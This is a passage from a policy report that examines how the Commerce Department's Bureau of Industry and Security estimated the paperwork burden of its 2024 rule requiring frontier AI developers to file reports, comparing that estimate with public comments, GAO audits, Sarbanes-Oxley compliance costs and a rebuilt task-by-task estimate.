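Some of the requests conflict. SIIA wanted a shorter survey limited to what national security requires, but it also wanted to let companies give more open-ended answers, for example to explain that they apply some safety measures in the finished application rather than in the model. Companies may reasonably prefer writing a longer, accurate answer to ticking a box that misrepresents them, but open-ended questions take the most time.

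CCIA asked BIS to develop the questionnaire through an open consultation, and the Chamber wanted BIS, after clarifying the requirements, to meet with the companies likely to be covered. Either step would have let BIS ask how long the questionnaire would take to answer.

### What the developers asked for

AI companies also filed their own comments. Bullock reports that Anthropic asked for semi-annual reports, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to limit how it used that information. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts AI models built by others, also commented.

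According to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting itself. He mentions no estimate of hours from them, and no one else seems to have published a counter-estimate.

BIS may have received burden data privately, because it let commenters mark business information as confidential if they also filed a public version. A developer could therefore have told BIS how long the January survey took without telling its competitors. This possibility limits what anyone can infer from the public comments, but it also makes confidentiality a weak justification for an association that offered no data.

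### Open-source projects and the case for withdrawal

Other critics were less concerned with the number of hours than with who would have to do the reporting. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* focuses on open-source projects, in which many people, often in different countries, contribute to a model that anyone can use. BIS planned to ask who owned and possessed a model's weights. The think tank argued that ownership and possession are often unclear in such projects, and that contributors are not equipped for the administrative and legal work of determining them.

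Mozilla gave the example of an American programmer who contributes in their free time to a project that later crosses the threshold. The programmer has no control over the project and may not know who started it or what is planned for it. Because the proposal covered individuals as well as companies, Mozilla asked what it would require of this person. If such contributors had to report, the number of respondents could go well beyond 15 and include people with no legal department. In 2024, however, very few projects of any kind were near 10^26 operations, and a run that large needs a sponsor with a great deal of hardware, who would be the obvious respondent.

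The Center for Data Innovation proposed replacing the computation threshold with one based on a model's performance. This might identify risky models better, but it could add to the paperwork. A company can work out from its plans whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations, but it has to train and test a model to find out whether the model exceeds a performance threshold. Many more companies might need to run the test than would need to report.

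Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It called the requirements burdensome and "unnecessary red tape", but did not quantify the burden in its announcement. It objected mainly on legal grounds, arguing that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law that the government should not use to require indefinite reporting on a civilian technology. A lower or more accurate burden estimate would not have answered that objection.

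### Commenters who wanted the reports, or more of them

Several research and advocacy groups supported the proposal, and a few of them mentioned its cost. The Center for AI Policy agreed in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that compliance would cost very little compared with developing large models or running computing clusters. Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe AI, described the rule as "narrow, non-burdensome" in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Neither group supported this point with an estimate of hours.

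The Center for AI Policy and the trade associations could both be right. If the true burden were 50,000 hours, ten times BIS's figure, it would cost about $6.7 million a year at twice the median wage of a research scientist. BIS's estimate would then be badly wrong, but the expense would still be small for companies of this size. Under the PRA, agencies are supposed to estimate the burden accurately even when respondents can easily afford the work.

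In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called the requirements "thoughtfully limited in scope". It also noticed that the preamble referred to red-team tests "that the company has conducted", but the regulatory text left those words out, a difference that affects the burden hours. METR proposed restoring the words for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. That would have strengthened the narrow reading, under which no company has to run new tests.

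METR's other suggestions would have added work. It listed results BIS could consider requesting, including scores on public benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people plan a biological attack. Companies can run many benchmarks automatically, but studies with human participants take far longer. The extra time would have been modest if BIS had asked only for results that companies already had.

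Other groups wanted still more information:

- MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested asking for an inventory of the chips in each cluster, details of large customers, recent security incidents, procedures for an emergency shutdown, and information about employees who had recently left.
- Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute and asked for the raw data from red-team tests, anonymous profiles of the testers, and a national registry of large collections of advanced chips.
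- Palisade Research proposed forecasts of dangerous capabilities, a summary form for readers who are not experts, and interviews every quarter with employees chosen by BIS.
- IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could report to BIS.

None of these groups estimated how long their additions would take. Some would have added substantially to the original estimate of 5,000 hours a year. For example, if BIS held ten two-hour interviews a quarter at each of 15 companies, the interviews would take 10 × 2 × 4 × 15 = 1,200 hours a year, almost a quarter of that estimate. MIRI's customer question would take much longer for a cloud provider that does not already know what its customers are doing. BIS could ask about more than the four topics in the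 rule, so it could have adopted many of these suggestions without changing the regulation. The estimate would then have been too low even if it was right in September 2024.

The groups also differed from the industry over timing, as the table shows.

| Commenter | Regular schedule | Reports in between |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber | Annual | None proposed |
| SIIA and CCIA | Annual or semi-annual | None proposed |
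| Anthropic, according to Bullock | Semi-annual | None mentioned |
| Center for AI Policy | Quarterly | None mentioned |
| Encode Justice | Quarterly | On request, within two weeks of a large training run or before a release |
| MIRI | Quarterly | Promptly after an unplanned development, for example within one business week |
| Chaudhry | Quarterly | Within a week of discovering unforeseen behaviour |
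| Palisade Research | Quarterly | Within five days of a major advance with security risks |
| IAPS | Quarterly | On request |

MIRI considered reporting less often than every six months insufficient. A semi-annual schedule with prompt reports of unexpected events might therefore have been a workable compromise, but it would have made the burden hours harder to predict, because BIS would have had to forecast the number of such events.

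Both sides agreed that BIS needed something safer than ordinary email. SIIA suggested a secure government portal as a model, METR asked for end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. Setting up such a system would take companies some time, but probably very little compared with writing the answers.

### How good the evidence was

The trade associations' members were in a good position to know how long the reports would take. Some had probably answered the January survey.

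SIIA or its members had apparently seen the January questionnaire, since SIIA's comment addressed details that the proposed rule doesn't mention. The comment recommended that the questions focus less on whether a company would "pause" development, asked for changes to the questions about outside evaluators, and discussed the benchmarks that the questionnaire collected. A member that had answered the questionnaire could have checked how many hours its staff had spent on it, or at least made an informed guess.

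Even that number would have needed some interpretation. The January survey was each company's first, so staff had to work out what the questions meant and where to find the information. No company had yet filed a quarterly update. A company that spent 300 hours on the survey might spend 1,200 hours a year if every quarterly report took as long, or 600 if each of the next three took 100 hours. "Experience" therefore supports a claim about the first report much better than a claim about the annual total.

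The associations also had a reason to stress the burden, because they wanted fewer reports. The Chamber and CCIA both cited the low estimate in arguing for less frequent reporting. The associations gave no figure and described no method, so nobody could check whether they were exaggerating. BIS had less to gain from a low estimate, because its generic clearance had room for many times 5,000 hours.

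The three comments are probably not independent evidence. They contain the same division by 15 and similar requests about confidentiality, and SIIA and CCIA cite the same Frontier Model Forum paper. Large technology companies often belong to several associations, so the comments may reflect the experience of the same few members.

The comments still give some reason to think BIS's estimate was too low. The people who would do the work said so, and the Chamber's list of teams makes the claim plausible. But the comments don't show the size of any error, because "vastly" could mean twice as many hours or twenty times as many.

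BIS's evidence was no better, since it published neither times from the January survey nor any other basis for its estimate. The PRA regulation requires the agency to support its estimate, so the associations could object to it without proving a different number.

### What might have changed the estimate

A comment can be useful without much data. The distributor persuaded the FDA to raise its medication-guide estimate just by pointing out a missing step. The Chamber came closest to this by naming the teams involved, but it did not say what each team would do or how long the work would take.

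An association could have collected its members' times and published them without names. Suppose it had reported that four members spent 180, 240, 310 and 650 hours on the January survey, an average of 345, and that they expected each of the year's three later updates to take 100 hours. A company's first year would then take 345 + 3 × 100 = 645 hours, and 15 companies would need 9,675 hours. These numbers are invented, but with real ones BIS could have asked whether the four companies were typical, whether the 650 hours included safety tests that the company would have run anyway, and whether an update would really take 100 hours if little had changed.

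The commenter would also have had to state which version of the rule the estimate was based on. An estimate based on a full questionnaire every quarter does not help an agency that intends to accept a one-line notification from most companies.

All three associations addressed their comments to the Commerce Department, understandably, since the proposal did not direct them to OIRA. Sending OIRA a copy might also have helped, because it had more reason than BIS to look for mistakes in the estimate.

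Better data might have corrected the estimate without getting the associations what they wanted, because the PRA sets no limit on hours and BIS could have accepted 9,675 hours and kept the quarterly schedule. That figure might even have hurt their case, since it works out to 645 hours a year per company, about a third of one employee's time, and some of these companies are among the richest in the world. BIS never had to respond to the comments because it did not issue a final rule.

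## How past estimates compared with later costs

Agencies rarely measure how long a form took people to complete, so few burden estimates can be compared with the real figure. The best evidence comes from GAO's audit of agencies' arithmetic and from surveys of what companies spent on one expensive corporate reporting rule. GAO found errors that made some estimates too high and others too low. The surveys suggest that the corporate rule cost around ten times the official estimate, although much of that money went on work other than paperwork.

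### GAO's check of 200 estimates

For its 2018 audit, *Paperwork Reduction Act*, GAO selected the 50 collections with the most burden hours at each of four agencies: the IRS and the Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS), Agriculture and Transportation. It rechecked the calculations for the two largest at each agency. Those eight collections accounted for about 59 percent of all federal burden hours.

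GAO found arithmetic errors at all the agencies except the IRS. Transportation staff left a 30-second task out of their estimate for vehicle inspections, using 170 seconds per response instead of 200. Their total came to 2,564,615 hours when it should have been 3,017,194. The difference is about 90 times the total burden BIS estimated for its AI rule. A department official told GAO the mistake was not material to compliance with the PRA.

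The Department of Agriculture's supporting statement for its rule on country-of-origin food labels overstated the paperwork burden by 171,444 hours because it used the wrong number of respondents. It also understated the cost of keeping the records. GAO calculated $463.2 million from the department's own assumptions, while the statement gave $358.7 million in a table and $192.9 million in the text.

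HHS made the largest error, overestimating the burden of a 2013 collection on health insurance by about 12.8 million hours. Officials blamed two arithmetic mistakes, which they corrected when they renewed the collection in 2017. The supporting statement listed 30,708 hours, while reginfo.gov listed 12,845,827. OMB told GAO that its reviewers check calculations for accuracy, but they had approved all of these estimates.

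Agencies put no dollar value on respondents' time in 76 of the 200 collections, including all 50 from the IRS, and OMB approved those too. Where employees answered on behalf of an employer, agencies left out employee benefits in 84 of 119 cases.

GAO could tell whether an agency had multiplied correctly, but it did not time anyone filling in a form. If an agency estimated 10 hours for a report that takes 100, the estimate would have passed as long as the multiplication was right. The sample also consisted of very large collections, which agencies presumably have more reason to check than a small one like the AI rule.

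### How often the public corrects an estimate

Public comments are supposed to catch inaccurate burden estimates, but few people submit them. Of the 161 collections in GAO's sample that had a 60-day notice, 35 received comments, and only 10 received comments about the burden. Agencies raised their estimates in two of those 10 cases, and in five others they kept the estimate but explained it better.

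In one of the two successful cases, a trade association told the Department of Agriculture that developing an organic food label and getting it approved took 10 to 60 hours. The department raised its estimate from one hour to 10, but went no higher because the association had no formal survey to support its range. In the other case, a commenter pointed out that many truck drivers' medical certificates expire in less than two years, and the Department of Transportation raised its total estimate from 9.8 million hours to 10.2 million.

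People can comment more usefully when the agency explains how it calculated its estimate. Nine of the ten notices that drew comments on burden gave the number of respondents, the frequency and the time per response, or enough information to calculate them. GAO contrasted an estimate of 19 minutes for a household to apply for food assistance with one that gave only a total of 284,599 hours for a tax form. A household can say whether 19 minutes is about right, but hardly anyone can judge the total. BIS published only a total for its AI rule, so the trade associations that called it too low had to guess the assumptions behind it.

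Agencies tend to assume that a burden estimate is accurate if nobody comments on it, but the public rarely comments. Transportation officials told GAO that they make this assumption about the hours per respondent, and one added that stakeholders would tell OMB if an estimate were wrong. OMB also relies on public comments, because it regards the Federal Register notice as the main way to consult the public.

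OIRA's own reviews can help more. The think tank Niskanen Center (2025), in a proposal for reforming the Act, says these reviews have removed a great deal of unnecessary burden but are useful for only a small fraction of collections.

### What changed after the audit

GAO made 11 recommendations and had closed nine of them by early 2026, according to its *Paperwork Reduction Act* status page. OMB helped produce an online guide that tells agencies to include benefits in wage rates. The Department of Agriculture now requires staff to ask people outside the department about the burden, and different people at each renewal. The Department of Transportation added the three basic numbers to its templates for notices.

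In January 2026, more than seven years after the audit, HHS told GAO that it was still working on its review process and had not finished a new policy. The Department of Transportation has told staff to engage more with the public, but the 2023 example it gave GAO did not show anyone asking about burden hours.

GAO closed the nine recommendations because agencies had adopted new guidance, templates and training. Its status page mentions no second check of the arithmetic, so it is unclear whether agencies now make fewer mistakes.

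The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Paperwork Reduction Act Efficiencies* that OIRA offer agencies more training. It also suggests improving the database through which agencies submit requests, which some find confusing. These changes might prevent a mismatch like the one at HHS, but they would not help an agency find out how long an unfamiliar task takes.

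### The Sarbanes-Oxley estimate

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives a rare chance to compare an estimate with what companies later spent. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's *internal control over financial reporting* every year. These are the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve large payments. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine and report on the managers' assessment, which is called *attestation*.

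The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, had to write the detailed rules. Congress had asked for an annual assessment, but the SEC (2002) proposed a full evaluation every quarter as well. Eight commenters thought the SEC's burden estimate was much too low. Few offered an alternative, and none of the alternatives would fit companies of all sizes. Intel, the chipmaker, wrote that the estimate was off by a factor of at least 100.

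So far this resembles the dispute over the AI rule. But SEC staff then talked to several of the commenters and revised the estimate. They also changed the rule so that companies had to evaluate only significant changes each quarter.

In the final rule, the SEC (2003) estimated that companies would spend an average of 383 hours on the annual report and 5 hours on each of three quarterly reports, or 398 hours a year. It assumed that company staff would do three-quarters of the work at $200 an hour and that outside professionals would do the rest at $300. It estimated the total cost at $1.24 billion a year, or about $91,000 per company. A separate SEC (2003) document divides the per-company figure into $55,647 for staff and $35,286 for outside professionals.

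The 383 hours are an average over three years. The SEC assumed that the work would fall by 75 percent after the first year. If the first year takes *x* hours, then (*x* + 0.25*x* + 0.25*x*) ÷ 3 = 383, so *x* is 766. Each of the next two years would take about 192 hours. At the SEC's hourly rates, a company would spend about $175,000 in the first year and $46,000 a year after that, including the quarterly reports.

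### What companies said they spent

The first large surveys gave much higher numbers. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion. The companies had expected to spend an average of $3.14 million but spent $4.36 million, according to iTnews' *No joy as SOX costs more than estimated*. So they also guessed too low, even though they knew their own accounts and had good reason to budget correctly.

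In 2006 the SEC listed six surveys of this kind, from business groups, a law firm and consultants, but said it had not verified them. Many did not separate the cost of the auditor's attestation from other costs. The SEC then ran its own survey, which members of the congressional small business committees had encouraged, according to its request for OMB approval.

SEC staff economists (2009) surveyed finance executives online in December 2008 and January 2009. The SEC and the board that oversees auditors had already made compliance easier through reforms in 2007. The table compares the survey results with the original estimate.

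| Source | Companies | Attestation included? | Average annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2003 | All | No | $91,000 |
| Financial Executives International | 217, mostly large | Yes | $4.36 million |
| SEC survey, year before the reforms | Subject to both parts | Yes | $2.87 million |
| SEC survey, year after the reforms | Subject to both parts | Yes | $2.33 million |
| SEC survey, year after the reforms | Management assessment only | No | $336,000 |

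The $2.33 million and $91,000 figures are not directly comparable, because the SEC left the auditor's attestation out of its estimate. The economists reported that, for companies subject to both requirements, the managers' assessment and the attestation cost about the same, which puts the managers' share at roughly $1.2 million. Subtracting the $652,000 that these companies attributed to the auditor's work on internal control gives a higher figure of about $1.7 million.

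The 2003 estimate was also an average for companies of all sizes. Of the 8,215 companies on the survey list, 4,286 were subject to both parts. Counting the others at $336,000 each gives an overall average of between $770,000 and $1.0 million, or about 8 to 11 times the estimate. This calculation is rough because the companies that answered may differ from those that didn't, and because the economists had to put a price on staff time.

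A few very large companies pull the averages up. Among companies that had only the management assessment, which were mostly small, the median cost was $162,000. The SEC had expected companies with revenues below $100 million to need about 100 hours a year, or $22,500 at its rates. Many of the small companies were in their first year, when the estimate under the SEC's method would be about twice as high, or $45,000. The typical small company spent between three and four times that first-year estimate.

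#### Did the companies exaggerate?

Companies that disliked the rule had a reason to overstate its cost, and only 35 percent of those on the list responded. To test for bias, the SEC economists telephoned 500 randomly chosen companies to encourage them to take part. These companies gave much the same answers as those that had volunteered.

The economists also compared the audit fees that companies reported in the survey with the fees in their public filings. The survey figures were lower, averaging $1.76 million against $1.98 million for the most recent year. The economists attributed the difference to the survey's narrower definition of fees. The comparison showed no sign that companies had exaggerated their audit fees. Staff hours are harder to verify, and they could make up more than half of the cost.

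### How the cost changed over time

Costs fell after the first year. A study reported by Compliance Week attributed the drop to experience, fewer problems to fix, and documentation that companies had to write only once. The later SEC survey found that average costs fell 19 percent around the 2007 reforms for companies subject to both parts. These companies expected the combined fall to reach 29 percent by the following year.

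That is well short of the 75 percent the SEC assumed in 2003, although the survey did not start from the expensive first year. Some costs ended once companies had set up their systems, but others recurred every year.

More recent evidence is mixed. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites surveys by Protiviti, a consulting firm, in which companies' internal costs stayed fairly flat from 2016 to 2023, but auditors and finance executives told GAO that costs had risen. One member of a company's audit committee said auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, which raised the fees from about $900,000 to $3 million.

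GAO also followed audit fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption from attestation. The median fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change and by another $47,000 the year after. In this sample, which was not representative, fees jumped and then leveled off without falling back to their earlier amount.

### Paperwork or the work behind it?

Part of the gap exists because the SEC left out the attestation and counted only half an hour for filing the auditor's report. It left out the attestation because the Act itself required it and the auditors' oversight board would set the standards. Commenters had already warned that the audit work might be expensive, and it turned out to be about half of the cost for companies subject to both parts.

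The SEC's 383-hour estimate covered the managers' evaluation as well as the report on it, and its first-year figure was meant to include new processes and staff training. The 8-to-11-fold gap remains even without the attestation, so the SEC must have underestimated the evaluation or left out work that companies had to do before it.

Some of that earlier work was overdue, and the SEC called it "deferred maintenance". The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act already required companies to keep adequate accounting controls, but when managers had to assess those controls, many found missing documentation and weak checks that needed repair.

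It is debatable whether those repairs should count as a cost of the reporting rule. A company that fixed its controls in 2004 was doing what the older law already required, and the usual-and-customary exclusion follows similar reasoning. But the company would probably have kept postponing the work without section 404, and it had to pay for it that year.

The surveys do not separate spending on documenting, testing and repairing, so nobody can say how much of the gap was paperwork in the ordinary sense. In the SEC survey, 73 percent of respondents said that compliance had improved their internal controls, which suggests that a good part of the spending went to something other than reporting. Internal costs are still hard to isolate because, as GAO explains, the same staff and software often serve other purposes.

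Multiplying BIS's 5,000-hour estimate by ten would be a mistake because Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies assess their own financial controls every year, while the AI proposal, read narrowly, only required developers to report tests they had already run. Sarbanes-Oxley would be a much better guide to a rule that required developers to run and document new tests.

### Estimates that were too high

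The errors at HHS and the Department of Agriculture show that agencies sometimes overestimate. GAO listed 19 HHS collections whose burden hours differed between the supporting statement and reginfo.gov. The reginfo.gov figure was higher in 11 cases and lower in 8, which is close to the even split that careless errors would produce.

An agency's estimate can also be generous for a small task. In 2006 the SEC required some companies to add a two-sentence statement to their annual reports saying that no auditor had attested to the managers' assessment. The SEC supplied the wording and estimated 15 minutes per form, which seems plenty of time to copy the statement, even with a lawyer checking it. It assumed that outside professionals at $400 an hour would do a quarter of the work. For the main annual report form, this came to 1,289 hours of staff time and $171,294 in fees.

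BIS's own generic clearance probably overstates the burden as well, since its 308,000 hours work more like a ceiling than a forecast.

None of the cases here is a good example of an agency overestimating the hours per response and a later survey showing the error, which may be because nobody looks. Companies have no reason to tell an agency that a form took less time than it estimated, so comments almost always push estimates up, as they did for organic labels and medication guides. Sarbanes-Oxley is not typical either, because Congress probably would not have pressed for a study of what went wrong if compliance had cost what the SEC expected. The known cases therefore show that large underestimates happen, but not how common they are.

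### How the IRS measures taxpayers' time

The IRS comes closest to measuring burden properly, because it asks people who have just done the work. It uses two surveys for its two largest collections, the individual and business income tax returns. According to GAO, individuals report the time and money they spent preparing their returns, including software and paid help. Businesses report their employees' time separately from what they paid outside firms.

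When GAO did its audit, even the IRS still used an older model for the rest of its forms. That model could not put a dollar value on people's time and did not account for paid preparers or electronic filing. The IRS planned to move these forms to the newer model over several years, starting with those that affect the most taxpayers.

BIS could not use this method for 15 AI companies. The IRS can draw a representative sample from a huge population and use a statistical model to predict how the burden varies. Fifteen companies are too few to sample, and one unusual answer can change the result. If 14 companies need 300 hours each and one needs 3,000, the average rises from 300 hours to 480. BIS also could not publish separate figures for large and small companies without revealing individual companies' answers.

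A developer that knows it is one of 15 may want to exaggerate, and doing so can noticeably change the average, whereas one taxpayer's exaggeration has almost no effect on the national estimate.

Timing is another obstacle because a new rule has no past respondents to survey. OMB staff told GAO that consultation could be particularly useful at a collection's first renewal, once people have some experience answering. BIS had an advantage over most agencies because it could have asked the companies that answered its January 2024 survey. This would have required only a simple count, without a statistical model.

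### Who gains from a wrong number

An agency that wants a new collection approved generally benefits from a low burden estimate, because it has to show that it chose the least burdensome way to get the information, and a high estimate makes objections more likely. Respondents who want a less demanding rule benefit from a high estimate.

But agencies can also benefit from high estimates. Under a 2017 executive order, agencies had to offset the cost of new regulations, and OMB let them count paperwork reductions toward the offset. An agency with an inflated estimate for an old form could claim a large saving by simplifying the form. A high total for a generic clearance also lets an agency add surveys without asking for more hours.

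Respondents do not always exaggerate their costs. The finance executives in the SEC's survey reported their audit fees fairly, and the companies surveyed by Financial Executives International had underestimated their own costs. But both groups were reporting money they had already spent, whereas a trade association commenting on a proposed rule is trying to change it, and no one can check its estimate until the rule takes effect.

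OIRA is poorly placed to judge burden estimates because it seldom has its own data. Its reviewers rely mainly on the agency's figures and any comments submitted. They can check the agency's multiplication, but GAO showed that they often missed mistakes in it.

Many of the errors can be explained without assuming they were deliberate. HHS officials blamed staff shortages and tight deadlines, and Agriculture officials mentioned outside pressure and a rushed schedule. If agencies had made the errors on purpose, most would presumably have made the burden look smaller, but that was not the case. An agency that wanted a low figure could more easily have chosen a low number of hours per response, which neither OIRA nor GAO could have caught by redoing the arithmetic.

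## Rebuilding the estimate task by task

BIS could have shown where its 5,000 hours came from in a few lines. With start-up work averaged over a three-year approval, the formula is:

total hours per year = companies × (start-up hours ÷ 3 + reports per year × hours per report)

The estimate below assumes 15 companies, the top of BIS's range, and quarterly reports, as in the proposal. Each company spends 600 hours on start-up and 250 hours on each report. These hours are assumptions, because nobody has published times for a report of this kind. The table splits them by task so that readers can see which ones look wrong.

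| Task | Assumed hours per company |
|---|---|
| **Once, at the start** | |
| Working out which training runs and clusters the rule covers | 80 |
| Building a system to record computation | 240 |
| Setting up a procedure for collecting answers from each team | 120 |
| Writing the first full account of security and ownership | 100 |
| Training staff and arranging secure transfer | 60 |
| **Start-up total** | **600** |
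| **Every quarter** | |
| Forecasting training runs and clusters for the notice | 20 |
| Describing training work and its protection | 50 |
| Describing who holds the model weights and how they are protected | 30 |
| Writing up red-team results and safety measures | 70 |
| Answering other safety and security questions | 20 |
| Legal, trade-secret and executive review | 40 |
| Corrections and clarifications | 20 |
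| **Quarterly total** | **250** |

The result is an average of 15 × (600 ÷ 3 + 4 × 250) = 15 × 1,200 = 18,000 hours a year, 3.6 times BIS's figure. Together, the companies would spend 24,000 hours in the first year and 15,000 in each of the next two.

A quarterly report that takes 250 hours would occupy one person for about six weeks. If the five staff groups listed by the Chamber of Commerce split the work equally, each would spend 50 hours a quarter. That seems plausible for a developer with several large models but too much for a company that only owns a cluster.

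The table assumes that companies report only tests they have already run. If the rule required each company to run one new 2,000-hour red-team exercise a year, those exercises would add 30,000 hours, more than everything in the table combined.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table halves and doubles each input while leaving the others alone.

| Input | Starting value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
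|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Hours per report | 250 | 10,500 | 33,000 |
| Reports per year | 4 | 10,500 | 33,000 |
| Start-up hours | 600 | 16,500 | 21,000 |

The number of companies affects the total most because every hour in the estimate is multiplied by it. Start-up work has little effect once it is averaged over three years. An agency could misjudge the burden of building a tracking system by a factor of two and still estimate the total to within 17 percent.

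BIS knows the number of reports exactly because it chooses that number, and it can find out roughly how many companies own enough chips. The hours per report are the hardest input to know from outside. If writing up red-team results took 140 hours instead of 70, that change alone would add 4,200 hours to the total, almost as much as BIS's whole estimate.

The reporting schedule is the easiest input to change. One 250-hour report a year would bring the total down to 15 × (200 + 250) = 6,750 hours. That figure is probably too low, since a report on twelve months would have to cover more. If it took 500 hours, the total would be 10,500.

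BIS could have achieved much of the same saving and still received quarterly information. If each company wrote one full report of 250 hours and then three updates of 60 hours each, the total would fall to 15 × (200 + 250 + 180) = 9,450 hours. That reduction is about three-quarters of the saving from a single 250-hour report. This arrangement is close to the lighter reporting that BIS promised in the preamble.

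#### Getting back to 5,000

Four companies at 1,200 hours each would need 4,800 hours, which is close to BIS's figure. With 15 companies and the same start-up work, each quarterly report could take only about 33 hours if the total is to match BIS's figure, and that seems too short for a full questionnaire.

A mixed group of companies also comes close to BIS's estimate. Suppose eight of the 15 are developers that write one full report and three short updates, at 630 hours a year each. The other seven only own clusters, and each needs 150 hours to get ready and 20 hours a quarter, or 130 hours a year with the preparation averaged over three years. The total is 8 × 630 + 7 × 130 = 5,950 hours, 19 percent above BIS's figure.

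The estimate of 5,000 hours was defensible for a light version of the rule, but it is much harder to defend for the regulatory text, which left out the lighter option. If the same eight developers answered in full each quarter, they would need 10,510 hours.

### How many companies would report now

BIS's range of zero to 15 companies comes from a September 2024 Federal Register notice, which cited a list of large models that Rahman, Owen and You of the research group Epoch AI had published that April. BIS expected the Commerce Secretary to update the thresholds over time, as Executive Order 14110 directed, and those updates might have limited how many companies had to report. The order has since been revoked, so it no longer requires the Secretary to make them.

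The lower end of the range is certainly out of date. Five American companies compete to train the most capable models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They seldom publish how much computation they use, but it would be surprising if any of them still used less than 10^26 operations for its largest training runs.

Cloud providers are the other main group. In an earlier proposal from January 2024, the Commerce Department said four large providers dominated the market for rented computing. If all four own large enough clusters, and one of them is Google, the two groups total eight companies. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and companies planning to cross a threshold within six months, could bring the total to 15 or somewhat more. This is a rough count from public knowledge, but 15 still looks like a reasonable working figure for late 2026.

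Developers are more likely to cross the training threshold than the cluster threshold. Nvidia's B200 chip performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A company that rented 20,000 of them and ran them at 40 percent of full speed would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 64 days. Its cluster would be less than half the size of the proposal's cluster threshold.

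A developer with five models above the threshold is one respondent, so counting covered models does not give the number of companies. That developer may still have five sets of test results to write up. If each set took 70 hours, its quarterly report would take 530 hours instead of 250. As developers train more large models, the hours per report could therefore grow faster than the number of companies.

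### Counting at 16 bits or 8

The proposal sets the cluster threshold at 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations" per second but does not specify their precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. This omission changes who has to report because chips work faster on shorter numbers.

Nvidia rates the H100, the leading AI chip when BIS drafted the rule, at roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The threshold is therefore about 100,000 H100s if operations are counted at 16 bits and about 50,000 if they are counted at 8 bits. A company with 70,000 H100s would have to report only under the 8-bit count.

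Both readings have some support in the text. The threshold refers to a cluster's "theoretical maximum", which suggests using the fastest format the chip can handle. But it also includes the words "for AI training", and a company that trains its models with 16-bit numbers could argue that only the chip's 16-bit speed counts. That argument would weaken as more developers moved parts of their training to 8 bits.

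The threshold for models does not have this problem, because one operation counts as one whatever its precision.

BIS's export rules already contain a solution, a measure called total processing performance that multiplies a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either precision. A November 2026 rule on remote access to chips applies above a total of 12,000,000, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100 chips. BIS could have written the 2024 threshold as 1.6 billion on the same scale, which would fix it at about 100,000 H100 chips.

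Using the 8-bit count affects the list of respondents more than the total hours. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to report anyway, so the 8-bit count mostly adds companies that own clusters but have little else to report. Five more such companies, at 130 hours a year each, would add 650 hours a year.

### Estimates for cloud providers

The best comparison for the rebuilt estimate is the same department's January 2024 proposal. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity (Federal Register, 2024).

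The department printed the respondents and hours for each part of the work, which is more than BIS did eight months later:

| Work for cloud providers | Respondents | Hours each | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule and setting up customer checks | 897 | 274, at the start | 245,229 |
| Updating the checks and certifying them | 929 | 91 a year | 84,494 |
| Educating foreign resellers and processing reports | 692 | 184 | 127,328 |

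A provider with foreign resellers would have spent 274 + 184 = 458 hours in its first year, while a company in the rebuilt AI estimate would spend 1,600. A higher figure is reasonable because the AI reports would cover more difficult subjects and come four times a year, but the comparison does not support an estimate far above 1,600 hours.

The respondent counts are less exact than they look. The figure of 692 is the midpoint between a low estimate of 6 companies and a high estimate of 1,378. The department did not know how many companies resold cloud services, or how many providers had foreign resellers. Its estimate of the total annual cost ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million. The high figure is more than 600 times the low one, mostly because of the uncertainty in the number of companies. BIS's range of zero to 15 respondents was much narrower.

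For processing reports, the department priced an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, each twice the mean wage for the occupation. It expected the manager to spend 8 to 40 hours a year and the lawyer 20 to 40, so at the low end the lawyer would do most of the work.

The department estimated that a single report on a foreign customer's training run would take 20 minutes on average. A quarterly report in the rebuilt estimate takes 750 times as long. Part of the difference is real, because a cloud provider would report a transaction while a developer would explain its own security and test results. But 20 minutes is very little if the provider has to judge what the customer's model can do. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out in their comment that BIS had not yet settled which capabilities counted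 or how big a model had to be to qualify as "large".

The estimate of the government's own cost contains an error. The department expected 500 notifications, each taking two officials 10 hours each to review at $102.30 an hour. It gave the total as $409,200, but those figures multiply to $1,023,000. If the notifications include the reports on training runs, the department also expected each report to take 20 minutes to write and 20 hours of officials' time to review.

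The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal, which was based on Executive Orders 14110 and 13984. Order 13984 dealt with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and contained no instruction about AI training.

### Estimates for chip exports

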